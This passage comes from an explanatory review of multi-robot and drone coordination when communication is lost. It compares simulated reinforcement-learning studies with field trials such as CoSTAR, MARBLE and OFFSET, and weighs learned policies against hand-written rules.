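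The result is useful because nobody chose the losses to suit the policy. But with only 25 flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%, and the drone started an average of only about three metres from its goal. The losses also affected the link between the drone and its own policy, so a long outage would have left it with no policy to follow.

Simulated teams are far larger and face much heavier communication loss. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) tested 20 to 100 robots at loss rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The researchers trained a separate policy for each combination of team size and loss rate and tested it only at the rate used in training, so the results don't show how the policies would perform at other rates.

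### How far the field record supports the simulations

The underground trials support the warning that outages can be long and depend on terrain. If CoSTAR's robots had sent one message a second, the longest outage on the competition course would have meant 1,058 missed messages in a row. The mean outage in Hu and colleagues' standard test is ten steps, and some of the simulated games described earlier last only 25 steps. A method could do very well in those tests without facing an outage as long as CoSTAR's.

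None of the trials tested MARO, Herald or a similar predictor, so they don't show whether predicted messages would remain useful for that long. The measured gains from these predictors come from simulated teams, and Kafadar and colleagues describe physical drone swarms as "a natural next step" for their own version of MARO.

Simulations can also draw attention away from failures that better handling of lost messages would not prevent. The Northrop team attributed most failed tasks to vehicles that couldn't locate themselves or navigate accurately. Two of MARBLE's four robots stopped working before the end of the hour, one after a hardware fault and the other after slipping on a rock. In another Starling experiment, the satellites were supposed to plan and carry out their own manoeuvres, but navigation and timing errors prevented them from carrying out any.

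Most of the larger trials still use hand-written coordination, in the air, underground, underwater and in orbit. One advantage is that engineers can change it quickly. During the final OFFSET exercise, the Northrop team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a recovery point. It wrote the behaviour and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than 70 aircraft. Between the first two days of competition, CoSTAR changed how its robots handled different types of data. Much less unsent data built up on the second day, although that run also had fewer robots and more relays.

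A change to a hand-written rule can also introduce mistakes, but a person can read the rule and work out which situations it affects. A retrained policy needs a full new round of tests, so learned coordination has to perform clearly better than simple rules to be worth the extra testing. Engineers could measure the difference by running a learned team and a rule-based team over the same course, with the same vehicles and imposed outages.
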